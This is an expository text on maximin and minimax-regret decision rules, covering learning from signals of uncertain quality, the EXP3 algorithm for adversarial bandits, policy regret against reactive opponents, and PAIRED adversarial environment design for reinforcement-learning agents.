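An agent that always reports ½ loses exactly ¼, whatever the answer and however good the signals. If the signals are useless, any other report x has a larger expected loss, ¼ + (x − ½)². Nature therefore makes the signals useless, and the only policy that keeps the worst expected loss down to ¼ is to report ½ every time, even after a million yes signals in a row. Such a run is almost impossible with useless signals, but reporting anything else after it would still raise the worst-case expected loss by a minute amount. Like Savage's man with the ladder, the agent ignores evidence it already has.

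### Regret against an oracle, with one signal

Che, Li and Luo measure regret against an oracle that sees the same signals and knows their precision, but doesn't know the answer. The oracle reports the Bayesian probability that the answer is yes. The agent's regret is its expected loss minus the oracle's. With squared loss, this equals the average squared difference between their reports.

The oracle doesn't know the answer. If it did, regret would equal loss, as it does in hypothesis testing, and the minimax-regret agent would also report ½ forever.

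With a single signal, the oracle reports π after a yes and 1 − π after a no. If the agent reports a after a yes and 1 − a after a no, its report differs from the oracle's by |π − a| in both cases, so its regret is (π − a)². Since π can be anywhere from ½ to 1, the agent minimizes its worst regret by choosing the midpoint, a = ¾. It then reports ¾ after a yes and ¼ after a no, and its worst regret is 1/16, or 0.0625.

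| True precision | Regret if the agent ignores the signal (a = 0.5) | Regret at a = 0.75 | Regret if it fully trusts the signal (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 |

Nature's best strategy, called the least favourable prior, is to choose a useless signal half the time and a perfect one half the time. A yes is then correct with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾, so a Bayesian who held this prior would also report ¾. The agent's regret is 0.0625 with either signal and smaller with any signal of intermediate precision, so Nature gains nothing by changing its strategy.

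As in the bandit example, the agent gives up part of its guarantee. Its expected loss is 0.3125 with a useless signal and 0.0625 with a perfect one, while the maximin agent's is 0.25 in both cases.

### Why unlimited data leave some regret

More signals would let the agent see through a prior that mixes useless and perfect sources. Perfect signals all agree, and twenty useless ones almost never do. As n grows, Nature therefore has to replace the perfect source with a weaker one. Che, Li and Luo compute the solution for samples of up to 18 signals and find that the precision of the informative source falls towards ½ while the worst regret also falls. They then prove what happens in the limit. Nature uses a useless source with probability of about 0.524 and otherwise, with probability 0.476, a source whose precision is

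½ + 0.799/√n.

This is about 0.58 with 100 signals, 0.508 with 10,000 and 0.5008 with a million.

The square root appears because chance alone typically produces a surplus of about √n yes signals over no signals, or the reverse. If the precision approached ½ more slowly than 1/√n, the surplus from a real signal would eventually be much larger than the chance surplus. The agent could then tell that the source was informative and which answer was right, so it would agree with the oracle. If the precision approached ½ faster, the data would be too weak to move even the oracle away from ½, and an agent that ignored them would have no regret. Only at the rate 1/√n can the oracle still learn a good deal while the agent can't tell a real surplus from a chance one.

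The constant 0.799 fixes how strong the informative source is. Its signals produce an average surplus of about 1.6√n in favour of the true answer, with a standard deviation of about √n. The majority of the signals is then right about 94 per cent of the time, however large the sample. The constant 0.476 is how often Nature uses this source. The agent's best reply is the Bayesian belief for someone who accepts both numbers. For 10,000 signals, their formula gives roughly these reports:

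| Signals that say yes | Agent's report | Oracle's report if the source is useless | Oracle's report if the precision is 0.508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5,050 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 5,100 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.998 |
| 5,150 | 0.97 | 0.50 | above 0.999 |

With these constants, the integral gives a limiting regret of about 0.033. Even unlimited data cut the worst-case regret only to about half its value with one signal, so the typical gap between the agent's report and the oracle's falls from 0.25 to 0.18.

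Che, Li and Luo prove that the 1/√n rate and the positive regret persist beyond squared loss and two-valued signals. Both hold for any finite set of signals and any strictly proper scoring rule, meaning any loss that an agent minimises in expectation only by reporting what it believes. Their proof requires the useless source to be among the possibilities.

In an ordinary drug trial, by contrast, the worst-case regret of a good rule shrinks to zero as the sample grows. Nature can make two therapies hard to tell apart only by making their success rates nearly equal, and then choosing the worse one does little harm. Here Nature can weaken the evidence without reducing the harm of mistaking yes for no.

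### Learning from a fixed source

In the limit above, Nature picks a new source for each sample size. A source with precision 0.508 is close to the worst case for 10,000 signals, but after a million signals from that source, both the agent and the oracle are practically certain of the answer. The agent eventually learns the truth from any fixed source with precision above ½.

But the agent learns more slowly than the oracle. The oracle's expected squared error falls exponentially in n, while the agent's falls like exp(−C√n), where C = 4 × 0.799 × (2π − 1), so it still learns faster from a better source. Once the errors are small, squaring them (for example, reducing them from one in a thousand to one in a million) takes the oracle roughly twice as much data and the agent roughly four times as much.

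The delay comes from how the agent weighs each signal. For the oracle, each additional yes always multiplies the odds by π/(1 − π). The agent has to allow for a source that is barely better than chance, and the larger the sample, the weaker the source it has to allow for. It therefore gives each signal a weight proportional to 1/√n, so its confidence grows with √n instead of n.

For most purposes this does little harm. Suppose the precision is 0.7 and 70 out of 100 signals are yes. The oracle's odds on yes are over 500 trillion to one, and the agent's are about 150 to one, a probability of 0.993. The difference would matter to someone who needed near-certainty, but it has little effect on the squared loss, because few of the bets behind that loss have thresholds between 0.993 and 1.

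Caution about quality can lead to stronger beliefs. After one signal with a precision of 0.6, the agent reports 0.75, while the oracle reports 0.6. Che, Li and Luo find that when the source is informative, such overreaction occurs only in small samples, and they show that in large samples the agent almost surely underreacts.

A completely useless source is the exception, because the agent still treats its signals as evidence at every sample size, which the maximin agent never does. In about a third of large samples of pure noise, one answer leads by more than √n signals, and the agent gives that answer a probability of at least 0.68.

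### Maximin agents that assume informative signals

Economists have also modelled maximin agents that learn from many signals. According to Che, Li and Luo, these models avoid the trivial result by assuming that every possible source is informative, with a precision at least some fixed amount above ½.

The assumption has a large effect in the yes-or-no example. If the agent knows that the precision is at least 0.51, the worst case is 0.51, because a better source would only bring its reports closer to the truth. The maximin agent therefore reads the data like a Bayesian who is sure that the precision is 0.51. If the true precision is 0.7, this agent needs about 184 signals in a typical sample to become 95 per cent confident, while the oracle needs about 9. The minimax-regret agent, which assumes no minimum above ½, needs about 45 by the large-sample formula. As the assumed minimum approaches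 ½, the number for the maximin agent grows without limit. Whether the maximin agent learns, and how fast, thus depends on a minimum that someone must choose before seeing any data.

Even with informative signals, a maximin agent's learning depends on how it updates. *Efficient Learning from Ambiguous Information*, by Frick, Iijima and Ishii, compares updating rules by the agent's worst-case expected payoff before the signals arrive. Full-Bayesian updating computes a separate posterior for every source the agent thinks possible, and the agent then acts on the worst of them for the decision at hand. Maximum-likelihood updating first discards every source except those that best explain the data. If the signals' precision is either 0.6 or 0.9 and 90 out of 100 signals say yes, maximum-likelihood updating keeps only 0.9, while full-Bayesian updating keeps both.

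When the source stays the same over time, maximum-likelihood updating is the most efficient rule, and the widely used full-Bayesian updating is generically inefficient, sometimes highly so. Even when the source can change, the most efficient rule is a maximum-likelihood rule that treats the source as fixed. Che, Li and Luo note that the agent eventually learns the truth in the models with a fixed source.

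*Asymptotic Learning with Ambiguous Information* (Reshidi, Thereze and Zhang, 2025) studies a maximin agent that estimates a quantity from sources of uncertain precision, updating each of its priors separately. With unlimited data, each updated prior puts all its probability on a single value, but these values differ across priors and form an interval. The agent's final estimate is wrong except in special cases, and a small amount of uncertainty about precision can cause a large error.

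Precision may differ from one observation to the next, and Nature may choose it after seeing the sample. Suppose half the readings lie 1 unit above the truth, half lie 1 unit below, and any reading may deserve up to twice the weight of any other. The weighted average is then ⅓ unit above the truth if the high readings get double weight, and ⅓ unit below if the low readings do. More readings do not narrow this range. Che, Li and Luo rule this out by making Nature choose one precision for all signals and all samples. The regret that remains in their model comes entirely from sources that are barely informative.

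### Signals the agent did not ask for

In Che, Li and Luo's model, the agent gives up nothing to receive its n signals, and its actions don't affect how many it receives or what they show. The result therefore shows that a minimax-regret agent will use data of doubtful quality, but not that it will seek out such data.

A small extension suggests that it might. The agent can buy one signal at a cost of 0.05, and its regret is measured against an oracle that knows the signal's precision before deciding whether to buy. An agent that never buys has a regret of 0.20 when the signal is perfect. An agent that buys, then reports 0.7 after a yes and 0.3 after a no, has a regret of at most 0.09. A maximin agent would pay nothing for the signal, because it may be useless.

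This is a single purchase, but an exploring agent has to decide again after every signal. Some maximin models cover such repeated decisions. *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017) gives the agent a choice between bets on two urns, one with equal numbers of red and blue balls and one whose mix is unknown. The agent can delay choosing to watch a noisy signal of the unknown mix. It can be optimal not to learn at all, and if the agent does learn for a while, it never bets on the known urn afterwards. The model could explain why some people in experiments pass up chances to learn about an unknown urn with no apparent downside.

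In *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, Auster, Che and Mierendorff find that a maximin agent can also gather too much information. Their agent decides how long to collect evidence before taking an irreversible action. Compared with a Bayesian, it tends to experiment too much when its uncertainty is modest. When its uncertainty is high, it may stop too early to keep itself from experimenting too much later. So a maximin agent that chooses as it goes along does sometimes explore, but it can stop too early or too late.

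Che, Li and Luo leave to future research the corresponding problem for minimax regret when signals arrive one at a time. The agent would have to compare itself with an oracle at every step, and its regret about the past could conflict with its regret about the future.

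## Adversarial bandits and the EXP3 algorithm

In the earlier bandit example, a single trial showed which arm was better, because the unknown arm always paid the same. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, drop this assumption and every other assumption about where payoffs come from. Before the game, an opponent fills in a table with a payoff between 0 and 1 for each of K arms in each of T rounds (K now stands for the number of arms). The table need not follow any pattern, so an arm that has paid 0 for a thousand rounds may pay 1 from then on. In each round the agent picks an arm and sees only that arm's payoff for the round. Auer and colleagues had in mind problems such as routing data packets through a network, where the performance of each route may change in ways that no fixed distribution describes.

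### Regret against the best single arm

The usual comparator is the best single arm in hindsight, the arm with the highest total payoff over the whole table. Hindsight regret is that arm's total minus the agent's expected total.

A stronger comparator that received the best payoff in every round would make learning useless for minimizing worst-case regret. With two arms, the opponent could toss a fair coin in each round to decide which arm pays 1 and which pays 0. Every agent would then expect 0.5 a round while the comparator received 1, so the expected regret over T rounds would be T/2. An agent that picks an arm uniformly at random in every round never has a higher expected regret than this, because its expected payoff in each round is at most 0.5 below that of the better arm. Choosing at random and ignoring the payoffs would therefore be a minimax-regret policy.

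Comparing the agent with a single arm makes learning worthwhile but also sets a lower standard. Suppose two arms alternate between rewards of 1 and 0, with one giving 1 whenever the other gives 0. Each arm yields T/2 in total, so an agent that earns T/2 has no hindsight regret even though it missed half of the available reward. Auer and colleagues also consider comparators that may switch arms, and their regret bound for these grows with the number of switches.

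Randomising hardly mattered when the unknown arm paid a constant amount, but against this opponent the agent has to do it. If the agent's choices follow from its observations by a fixed rule, the opponent can work out each choice in advance and set that arm's reward to 0 and the other's to 1. Over T rounds the agent earns nothing, while the two arms together earn T, so the better one earns at least T/2. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) uses this argument to show that no deterministic policy can keep its worst-case regret below T/2.

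### How EXP3 chooses an arm

EXP3 is short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a version that works with losses, where an arm's loss is 1 minus its payoff. It keeps an estimate of each arm's total loss, starting at 0, and repeats four steps:

1. Give each arm the weight exp(−η × its estimated total loss), where η is a positive number called the learning rate.
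2. Divide each weight by the sum of the weights to get the arm's probability, and draw an arm.
3. Observe the payoff of that arm and compute its loss.
4. Divide the loss by the probability that the arm had in this round, and add the result to the arm's estimated total. Leave the other totals unchanged.

The division in step 4 corrects for the rounds in which the agent does not draw an arm. If an arm has a loss of 0.5 and a probability of 0.25, the estimate is 2 in a quarter of cases and 0 in the rest, which averages to 0.5. Every arm's estimate is therefore right on average, even if the agent rarely draws that arm.

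Here are three rounds with two arms, A and B, and a learning rate of 0.5, which is far too high for a long game but makes the changes easy to see.

| Round | Probability of A | Arm drawn | Payoff | Loss | Estimated loss | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.354 | B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.31 | 1.20 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.391 | A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 2.48 | 0.31 |

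In round 2, arm B gave a high payoff but still became less likely to be drawn, because any payoff below 1 adds to an arm's estimated loss. The probability of A therefore rose from 0.354 to 0.391, although the agent had learned nothing new about A. In round 3 the agent drew A and had a loss of 0.5. EXP3 divides this loss by the probability of drawing A, so it counts as 1.28, and the probability of A fell to 0.253.

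### The bound on regret

The proof tracks the sum of the weights, W. The agent's losses shrink W, but W is always at least the weight of the best arm, which shrinks only as fast as that arm's estimated losses grow. So the agent can't lose much more than the best arm does. Foster and Rakhlin (2023) sketch a similar argument in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*.

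At the start every weight is 1, so W = K. Let pᵢ be the probability of arm i in some round and eᵢ its estimated loss in that round. The round multiplies W by the sum over all arms of pᵢ exp(−ηeᵢ). Since exp(−x) is at most 1 − x + x²/2 when x is not negative, this factor is at most

1 − η Σ pᵢeᵢ + (η²/2) Σ pᵢeᵢ².

Only the drawn arm has an estimate above zero. Its estimate is its loss divided by p, the probability of drawing it, so the first sum is the agent's loss in this round. The second sum is at most 1/p. The expected value of 1/p is K, because each of the K arms contributes pᵢ · 1/pᵢ = 1.

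Taking logarithms and adding up the rounds shows that the average of ln W at the end is at most

ln K − η × (agent's expected total loss) + η²KT/2.

For any single arm, ln W is at least −η times that arm's estimated total loss, which on average equals its true total loss. Putting the two together and dividing by η gives

regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηKT/2.

A low learning rate makes the first term large because the agent is slow to leave a bad arm, while a high one makes the second term large because the agent overreacts to noisy estimates. Setting η = √(2 ln K/(KT)) makes the two terms equal and gives the bound √(2TK ln K).

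For K = 2 and T = 10,000, the learning rate is about 0.0083 and the regret bound is about 167, or 0.017 a round. For a million rounds, the bound is about 1,665, or 0.0017 a round. The opponent can make the total regret grow, but the average regret per round still falls to zero. An agent that doesn't know T in advance can lower the learning rate as it goes. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove a bound of 2√(TK ln K) for this case, which is about 235 at T = 10,000.

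If the agent saw the payoffs of all arms after every round, it would not need to divide by probabilities. The second sum would be at most 1, and the bound would drop to √(2T ln K), or about 118 in the example. Seeing only one arm's payoff therefore raises the bound by a factor of √K, as Seldin (2025) notes in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*. With a hundred arms, that factor is ten.

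### Why low regret requires exploration

Suppose arms A and B each pay either 0 or 1. A pays 1 with probability 0.5, and B pays 1 with probability 0.49 in one environment and 0.51 in another. An agent that never draws B gets the same data in both environments, so it must behave the same way in both. Over 10,000 rounds, its regret is 0 if B is worse and 100 if B is better.

Even 100 draws of B hardly help, because its average payoff still typically differs from the true probability by about 0.05 through chance alone, more than twice the difference between the two environments. An agent that then stops drawing B loses only 1 if B is the worse arm, but 99 if B is better. Reducing the chance error to 0.01 takes about 2,500 draws, and the agent loses 25 on them if B is worse. No policy can avoid both losses, because the agent can learn whether B is better only by drawing it, and B may be worse.

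The same argument gives a lower bound for any number of arms. If every arm is a fair coin, the agent draws some arm at most T/K times on average in T rounds, and chance moves that arm's average payoff by something like √(K/T). If the arm's probability of paying 1 is then raised by that amount, the agent can barely detect the change. It still draws other arms in most rounds and loses √(K/T) each time, or about √(KT) in total. Auer and colleagues prove that whenever T is at least K, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least √(KT)/20 against some table. For K = 2 and T = 10,000, this bound is about 7.

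The opponent in this proof is just a set of coins with fixed probabilities. So if the agent randomises, payoffs chosen by an adversary make the worst case little harder than random payoffs do. But the worst coins depend on the length of the game, T, as the worst source of signals did in Che, Li and Luo's model. If the coins stay the same as T grows, regret can be as low as a multiple of ln T. Even when the worst coins are chosen for each T, average regret approaches zero as T grows, as it does in an ordinary drug trial but not in Che, Li and Luo's model.

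The lower bound grows as √(KT), while the bound for EXP3 has an extra factor of √(ln K). Auer and colleagues left this gap open. According to Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, Audibert and Bubeck closed it in 2009 with a family of algorithms called INF, which replace the exponential function with a power function. In *Tsallis-INF*, Zimmert and Seldin (2018) reach the same rate with a related algorithm that does not require T in advance. Its constant is within a factor of 15 of the constant in the lower bound they use for comparison. The extra factor in the EXP3 bound matters little when there are few arms, since √(ln K) is below 1 for two arms and only 2.6 for a thousand.

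Tsallis-INF also has low regret when the payoffs come from fixed distributions, growing only as ln T. But Zimmert and Seldin construct changing environments in which UCB1 and Thompson sampling, two of the best-known algorithms designed for fixed distributions, have almost linear regret, even though the same arm is best in every round. Both algorithms explore, but they rely on past payoffs being representative of future ones.

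### Forced trials and trials that follow from the weights

To explore, the original EXP3 ignores its weights in a share γ of rounds and picks an arm uniformly at random, so every arm has at least a γ/K chance of being picked in each round. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, the recommended γ is about 0.009, which gives each arm at least 45 trials on average. Auer and colleagues explain that without these trials the algorithm might miss an arm that gives low rewards at first and high rewards later.

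Their version relies more on the forced trials because it works with payoffs instead of losses. A payoff raises the weight of the arm that earned it, so arms that the agent doesn't draw fall behind, and an arm that gets lucky early can keep being drawn and gaining weight. The proof also relies on the forced trials, which limit how large one estimate can be by keeping every probability above γ/K. The resulting bound is 2.63√(TK ln K), or about 310 in the example.

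When EXP3 updates its weights using losses, the drawn arm usually loses weight and the other arms gain probability. The exception is when the drawn arm's reward is exactly 1, the maximum. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi credit Stoltz with observing in 2005 that EXP3 does not need the forced trials. More recent descriptions, such as *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025), omit them and state a regret bound of √(2TK ln K).

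The weights alone can bring an agent back to an arm it has mostly stopped drawing. Suppose that arm A always pays 0.5, while arm B pays 0 for the first 1,000 rounds and 1 for the remaining 9,000. An agent that tries B once and gives up earns about 5,000 and has a regret of about 4,000. EXP3 starts with both arms equally likely and moves towards A. If the estimates stay close to their averages, the probability of drawing B falls to about 1.5 per cent after 1,000 rounds. After that, A's estimated total loss grows by about 0.5 a round while B's stays the same, so the two are level again after round 2,000. Soon afterwards the agent draws B almost every time, and its final regret is about 83.

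These figures are averages over the algorithm's random draws, and a single run can go much worse. An arm with a probability of 1 per cent gets an estimate of up to 100 whenever the agent draws it, so one unlucky draw can distort the weights for a long time. Auer and colleagues warn that the regret in a single run of the original algorithm might be of order T^(3/4), and forced trials don't prevent this. Their remedy, a variant called EXP3.P, gives every arm a bonus in every round, with larger bonuses for arms the agent was less likely to draw. With the constants in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's survey, the regret of EXP3.P in the example stays below about 1,680 with a probability of at least 99 per cent. That bound is weak for a game of 10,000 rounds, but it grows only as √T.

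### Maximin against the same opponent

The opponent can set every payoff to 0, so every policy has a guaranteed payoff of 0 and maximin leaves the agent indifferent between them. If one arm is known to yield 0.5 in every round, a maximin agent plays only that arm.

EXP3 can treat the known arm as one of its K arms. With one known and one unknown arm over 10,000 rounds, its regret bound guarantees an expected total of at least 5,000 − 167 = 4,833, however the opponent sets the unknown arm's payoffs. The maximin agent gets 5,000. If the unknown arm pays 0.9 on average, EXP3's expected total is at least 8,833, while the maximin agent still gets 5,000. An agent using EXP3 therefore gives up at most about 3 per cent of the 5,000 it could have guaranteed, though even that may be too much for an agent with a strict minimum to meet.

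When the agent plays a game against another player, low regret even leads to the maximin payoff. Suppose the agent and the opponent each choose heads or tails in each round, and the agent gets 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. An agent that knows these rules can guarantee an average of 0.5 by tossing a coin, and no policy guarantees more. If the agent doesn't know the rules and thinks every outcome may pay 0, then every policy has a worst case of 0, so maximin doesn't favor any of them.

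EXP3 comes close to 0.5 without knowing the rules or seeing the opponent's moves. In each of the T rounds, either heads or tails matches the opponent's move, so one of them matches at least T/2 times. The best single arm therefore averages at least 0.5, and EXP3 averages at least 0.483 over 10,000 rounds. Auer and colleagues prove more generally that the agent's average payoff approaches the maximin value of any unknown game of this kind at a rate of 1/√T. An agent that minimises regret in an unknown game can thus approach the payoff that maximin would guarantee if the game were known.

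### How close EXP3 comes to the minimax-regret policy

EXP3 isn't the exact minimax-regret policy, even for regret against the best single arm. Its worst-case regret grows with T at the optimal rate, and the two bounds show that the lowest possible worst-case regret for K = 2 and T = 10,000 is between 7 and 167. They don't determine the exact value or the optimal policy.

*A PDE-Based Analysis of the Symmetric Two-Armed Bernoulli Bandit* (2022) finds an exactly minimax optimal policy for a special case in which the two arms mirror each other, so a good result from one is as informative as a bad result from the other. But this symmetry removes the problem of exploration, because the agent learns the same amount from either arm. For two arms in general, the paper gives 1.665√T as the best upper bound for games of a given length and credits it to a different algorithm. At T = 10,000 this is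 again 167.

EXP3's main advantage over the exact policy is that it is easy to run. The agent stores one number per arm and updates one of them in each round. However, EXP3 can do poorly when the payoffs are less adversarial than the worst case.

Xu and Zeevi (2023), in *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning*, propose an algorithm that is closer to the idea of a least favourable prior. In each round it looks for a new belief about the payoffs and the best arm under which the agent expects high regret and learns little from its next draw, with a penalty for moving far from the previous belief. After the draw it updates this belief by Bayes' rule and uses the updated probability that each arm is best as the probability of drawing that arm in the next round. The algorithm therefore solves a series of smaller problems instead of computing one worst-case prior for the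 whole game, which is usually impossible. Its worst-case regret bound has the same rate as that of EXP3, but Xu and Zeevi report that it performed much better in experiments with payoffs from fixed distributions, from an adversary and from changing distributions.

### When the opponent reacts

So far the opponent has filled in the table before the game, so the agent's choices could not affect later payoffs. A reactive opponent can set each round's payoffs based on all the agent's earlier choices. The bound for EXP3 still holds against such an opponent, but hindsight regret loses most of its meaning. It is calculated from the payoff another arm would have given in each round, with the history that the agent's own choices produced held fixed. If the agent had played the other arm from the start, it would have produced a different history.

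Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, therefore propose policy regret, which compares the agent's total with what it would have earned by playing a single arm from the first round, given how the opponent would have reacted. If the opponent doesn't react, the two measures are equal. Policy regret is also closer to Savage's definition, in which each policy gets the payoff it would actually have earned. The only difference is that the comparator must keep to one arm.

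The main example is an opponent who reacts only to the first move. From round 2 on, every arm gives a reward of 0 if the agent started with arm A, and 1 if it started with any other arm. An agent that starts with A has no hindsight regret, because all the arms give the same reward in each later round. But it could have earned a total reward of about T by starting with B, so its policy regret is about T.

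The opponent can choose the bad arm based on the agent's policy. With two arms, every policy plays one of them first with probability at least 1/2, and the opponent makes that arm the bad one. The agent learns which arm was bad after one round, when it can no longer use the information. The expected policy regret is therefore at least about T/2, or 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. With K arms, it is at least about T/K. No algorithm can therefore guarantee that its average policy regret per round falls to zero against every opponent who reacts.

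EXP3's probabilities follow from its past draws and payoffs, so an opponent can calculate them with its own copy of the algorithm and use them against it. Suppose the opponent sets each arm's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 is about to give it. The arms EXP3 favours then have the highest losses, which pushes it back towards equal probabilities. With two arms, it loses about half the available payoff in every round. An agent that kept to one arm would have lost very little, because the opponent's copy of EXP3 would have lowered that arm's probability as its losses mounted, and the loss would have fallen with it.

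An agent can even reduce its hindsight regret by making every arm worse. Arora and colleagues describe an action to which the opponent always responds by setting every arm's loss to 1 in the next round. An agent that repeats this action has almost no hindsight regret, because every arm's loss is 1 in every round after the first.

The two measures can also conflict. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) shows this with an opponent that has a short memory. A slightly altered version of the paper's example has two arms, with rewards that depend on the last three rounds. If the agent used the same arm in all three, using it again gives a reward of 0.5 and switching gives 1. Otherwise, both arms give 0.

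An agent that never switches earns 0.5 a round. One that switches as often as it can earns 1 and then nothing for two rounds, an average of only a third. Never switching is therefore best in the long run and has practically no policy regret. Yet in every round the other arm would have paid 1, so over 10,000 rounds its hindsight regret is about 5,000. To keep hindsight regret low, the agent has to switch at least as often as it collects the 0.5 for staying. It then averages at most 0.375 a round and has a policy regret of at least about 1,250. (In the original example the opponent remembers only two rounds. There the conflict disappears, because an agent that switches every second round also averages 0.5, and has no regret by either measure.)

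A limit on the opponent's memory makes low policy regret possible. If the payoffs depend only on the current action and the previous m actions, the agent can divide the game into blocks longer than m and play a single arm throughout each block. EXP3 chooses the arm for each block and receives only the block's average loss as feedback. After the first m rounds of a block, the opponent remembers only the current arm, so the payoffs are the same as if the agent had played that arm from the start. Longer blocks reduce the share of rounds affected by earlier arms, but they also give EXP3 fewer decisions to learn from. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that, with the best block length, policy regret grows no faster than T^(2/3). According to Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, a later lower bound shows that this rate is the best possible. Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for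 √T.

Opponents in practice may pursue their own aims rather than try to raise the agent's regret. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues prove that two players who both use EXP3 in a repeated game have low policy regret as well as low hindsight regret. This is because EXP3 responds slowly. If one player had acted differently in a few recent rounds, the other's probabilities would hardly have changed, so the history that hindsight regret takes as given is close to what would have happened. The result holds for any low-regret algorithm that is stable in this sense, but it does not cover an opponent who reacts sharply to a single move.

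## Agents trained in environments chosen by an adversary

The earlier cases used maximin and minimax regret to choose an agent's moves, but the same rules can be used to choose the environments it trains in. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error, usually in simulation, and its developers have to decide which simulated environments to use. If they can't foresee what the agent will meet in use, they can leave the choice to an adversary, a second program that looks for environments in which the agent does badly. The agent learns very different things depending on whether the adversary looks for low payoff or high regret.

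### Three mazes

Suppose an agent has to reach a goal in a maze. It earns nothing if it fails and up to 1 if it succeeds, with more for a faster route. The adversary can choose from three mazes.

| Maze | Agent's payoff now | Best attainable payoff | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Hard but solvable | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that minimises payoff picks an unsolvable maze. Every policy earns 0 there, so the agent can't improve by practising in it. An adversary that maximises regret instead picks a hard but solvable maze, where the agent can improve. Once the agent learns to solve it, its regret there is 0, so the adversary has to find another maze that the agent fails but some other policy would solve.

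*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which maximin selects a policy that fails over one that can succeed. There are two environments. One policy earns 0 in both, and the other earns 100 in one and −1 in the other. Maximin picks the policy that always earns 0, much as it kept the bandit agent on its known arm. Minimax regret picks the other policy, whose largest regret is 1 instead of 100.

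Instead of using an adversary, developers often draw training environments at random, a method called domain randomisation. The agent then learns to do well on average, which can favour a policy that fails in some environments. In one example, one policy earns 75 in each of five environments, while five others each earn 0 in a different environment and 100 in the other four. If a payoff of 75 counts as success, only the first policy always succeeds, but its average is 75 and the others average 80. Minimax regret selects the first policy, because its largest regret is 25 and theirs is 100.

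Dennis and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose payoffs fall into two classes, success and failure, and the gap between the classes is wider than the range of payoffs within either. If some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, minimax regret selects such a policy. The proof applies to one policy at a time, and the result is weaker when agents can randomise over policies. An agent that draws one of the five unreliable policies at random has an expected payoff of 80 in every environment and a regret of 20. Minimax regret therefore ranks this agent above the reliable policy, even though the agent fails one time in five.

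### PAIRED

An adversary usually can't look up the best attainable payoff in an environment it has just made. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with the help of another agent. Their method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), trains three neural networks together. The protagonist is the agent that the developers want to train, the antagonist is another agent with the same task, and the designer sets the free features of the environment, such as the positions of the walls. Training repeats four steps:

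1. The designer builds an environment.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best payoff minus the protagonist's average payoff.
4. It adjusts the designer and the antagonist to raise this number, and the protagonist to lower it.

An unsolvable maze gives both agents a payoff of 0, so the designer gains nothing by building one. If faster solutions earn higher payoffs, the designer gains most from the easiest maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist does not, because the antagonist's payoff is highest there. The mazes should therefore start out simple and become harder as the protagonist improves.

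Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist plays a minimax-regret policy if two conditions hold. First, the three networks must be in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none of them could do better by changing alone. Second, the designer and antagonist must not be able to do better by changing together. Those two then act as a single opponent whose objective is the exact opposite of the protagonist's, so the minimax theorem applies.

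The condition on joint changes is essential. Suppose that neither agent ever moves and the designer always builds an unsolvable maze. The antagonist would still earn 0 if it started to move, and the designer would gain nothing by building a solvable maze, because both agents would stand still in it. The protagonist can't improve either, so this is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody has learned anything. The designer and antagonist could escape it only by changing together. Without the condition, Dennis and colleagues can show only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly. The theorem also doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium, and training may not reach one when several networks learn at once.

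### A comparison from 2020

Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED on a 13-by-13 grid where the designer placed the agent, the goal and up to 50 blocks. The agents saw only a 5-by-5 patch at a time, so they had to explore to find the goal. For comparison, the researchers trained agents on grids made by a payoff-minimising designer, which was the same network without an antagonist, and on grids with randomly placed objects. They also tried a version of the payoff-minimising method with several designers and agents.

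Only PAIRED kept producing longer solvable mazes as training went on, and only its agents learned to solve longer and longer ones. The researchers then tested the agents on mazes they had not trained on. Most of the agents coped with the simple ones. The two hardest, which a person had designed, gave these success rates:

| Test maze | PAIRED | Payoff-minimising designer | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
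| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from ten attempts by each of five separately trained agents, so 18 per cent means nine successes in 50. The three-maze example suggests the same ranking, but the samples are small and PAIRED agents still failed most of the time.

Another experiment used a simulated one-legged robot that hops forward while an adversary applies forces to its joints. Over 300 rounds of training, the researchers raised the adversary's maximum strength from a tenth of the robot's own strength to equal strength. At full strength, the payoff-minimising adversary made the task impossible, and the robot's reward dropped to zero for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary, which applied the same forces to the protagonist and the antagonist, kept the task feasible. The robot trained with PAIRED also performed better when the researchers changed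 its mass and the friction of the ground. A payoff-minimising adversary can work if its developers limit its strength carefully, but they then have to decide how hard the task should be.

### Regret against an imperfect antagonist

PAIRED's estimate of regret depends on how good the antagonist is. If the antagonist also earns only 0.1 in the hard maze of the example, the estimated regret is 0, the same as in the unsolvable maze, so the estimate gives the designer no basis for choosing between them.

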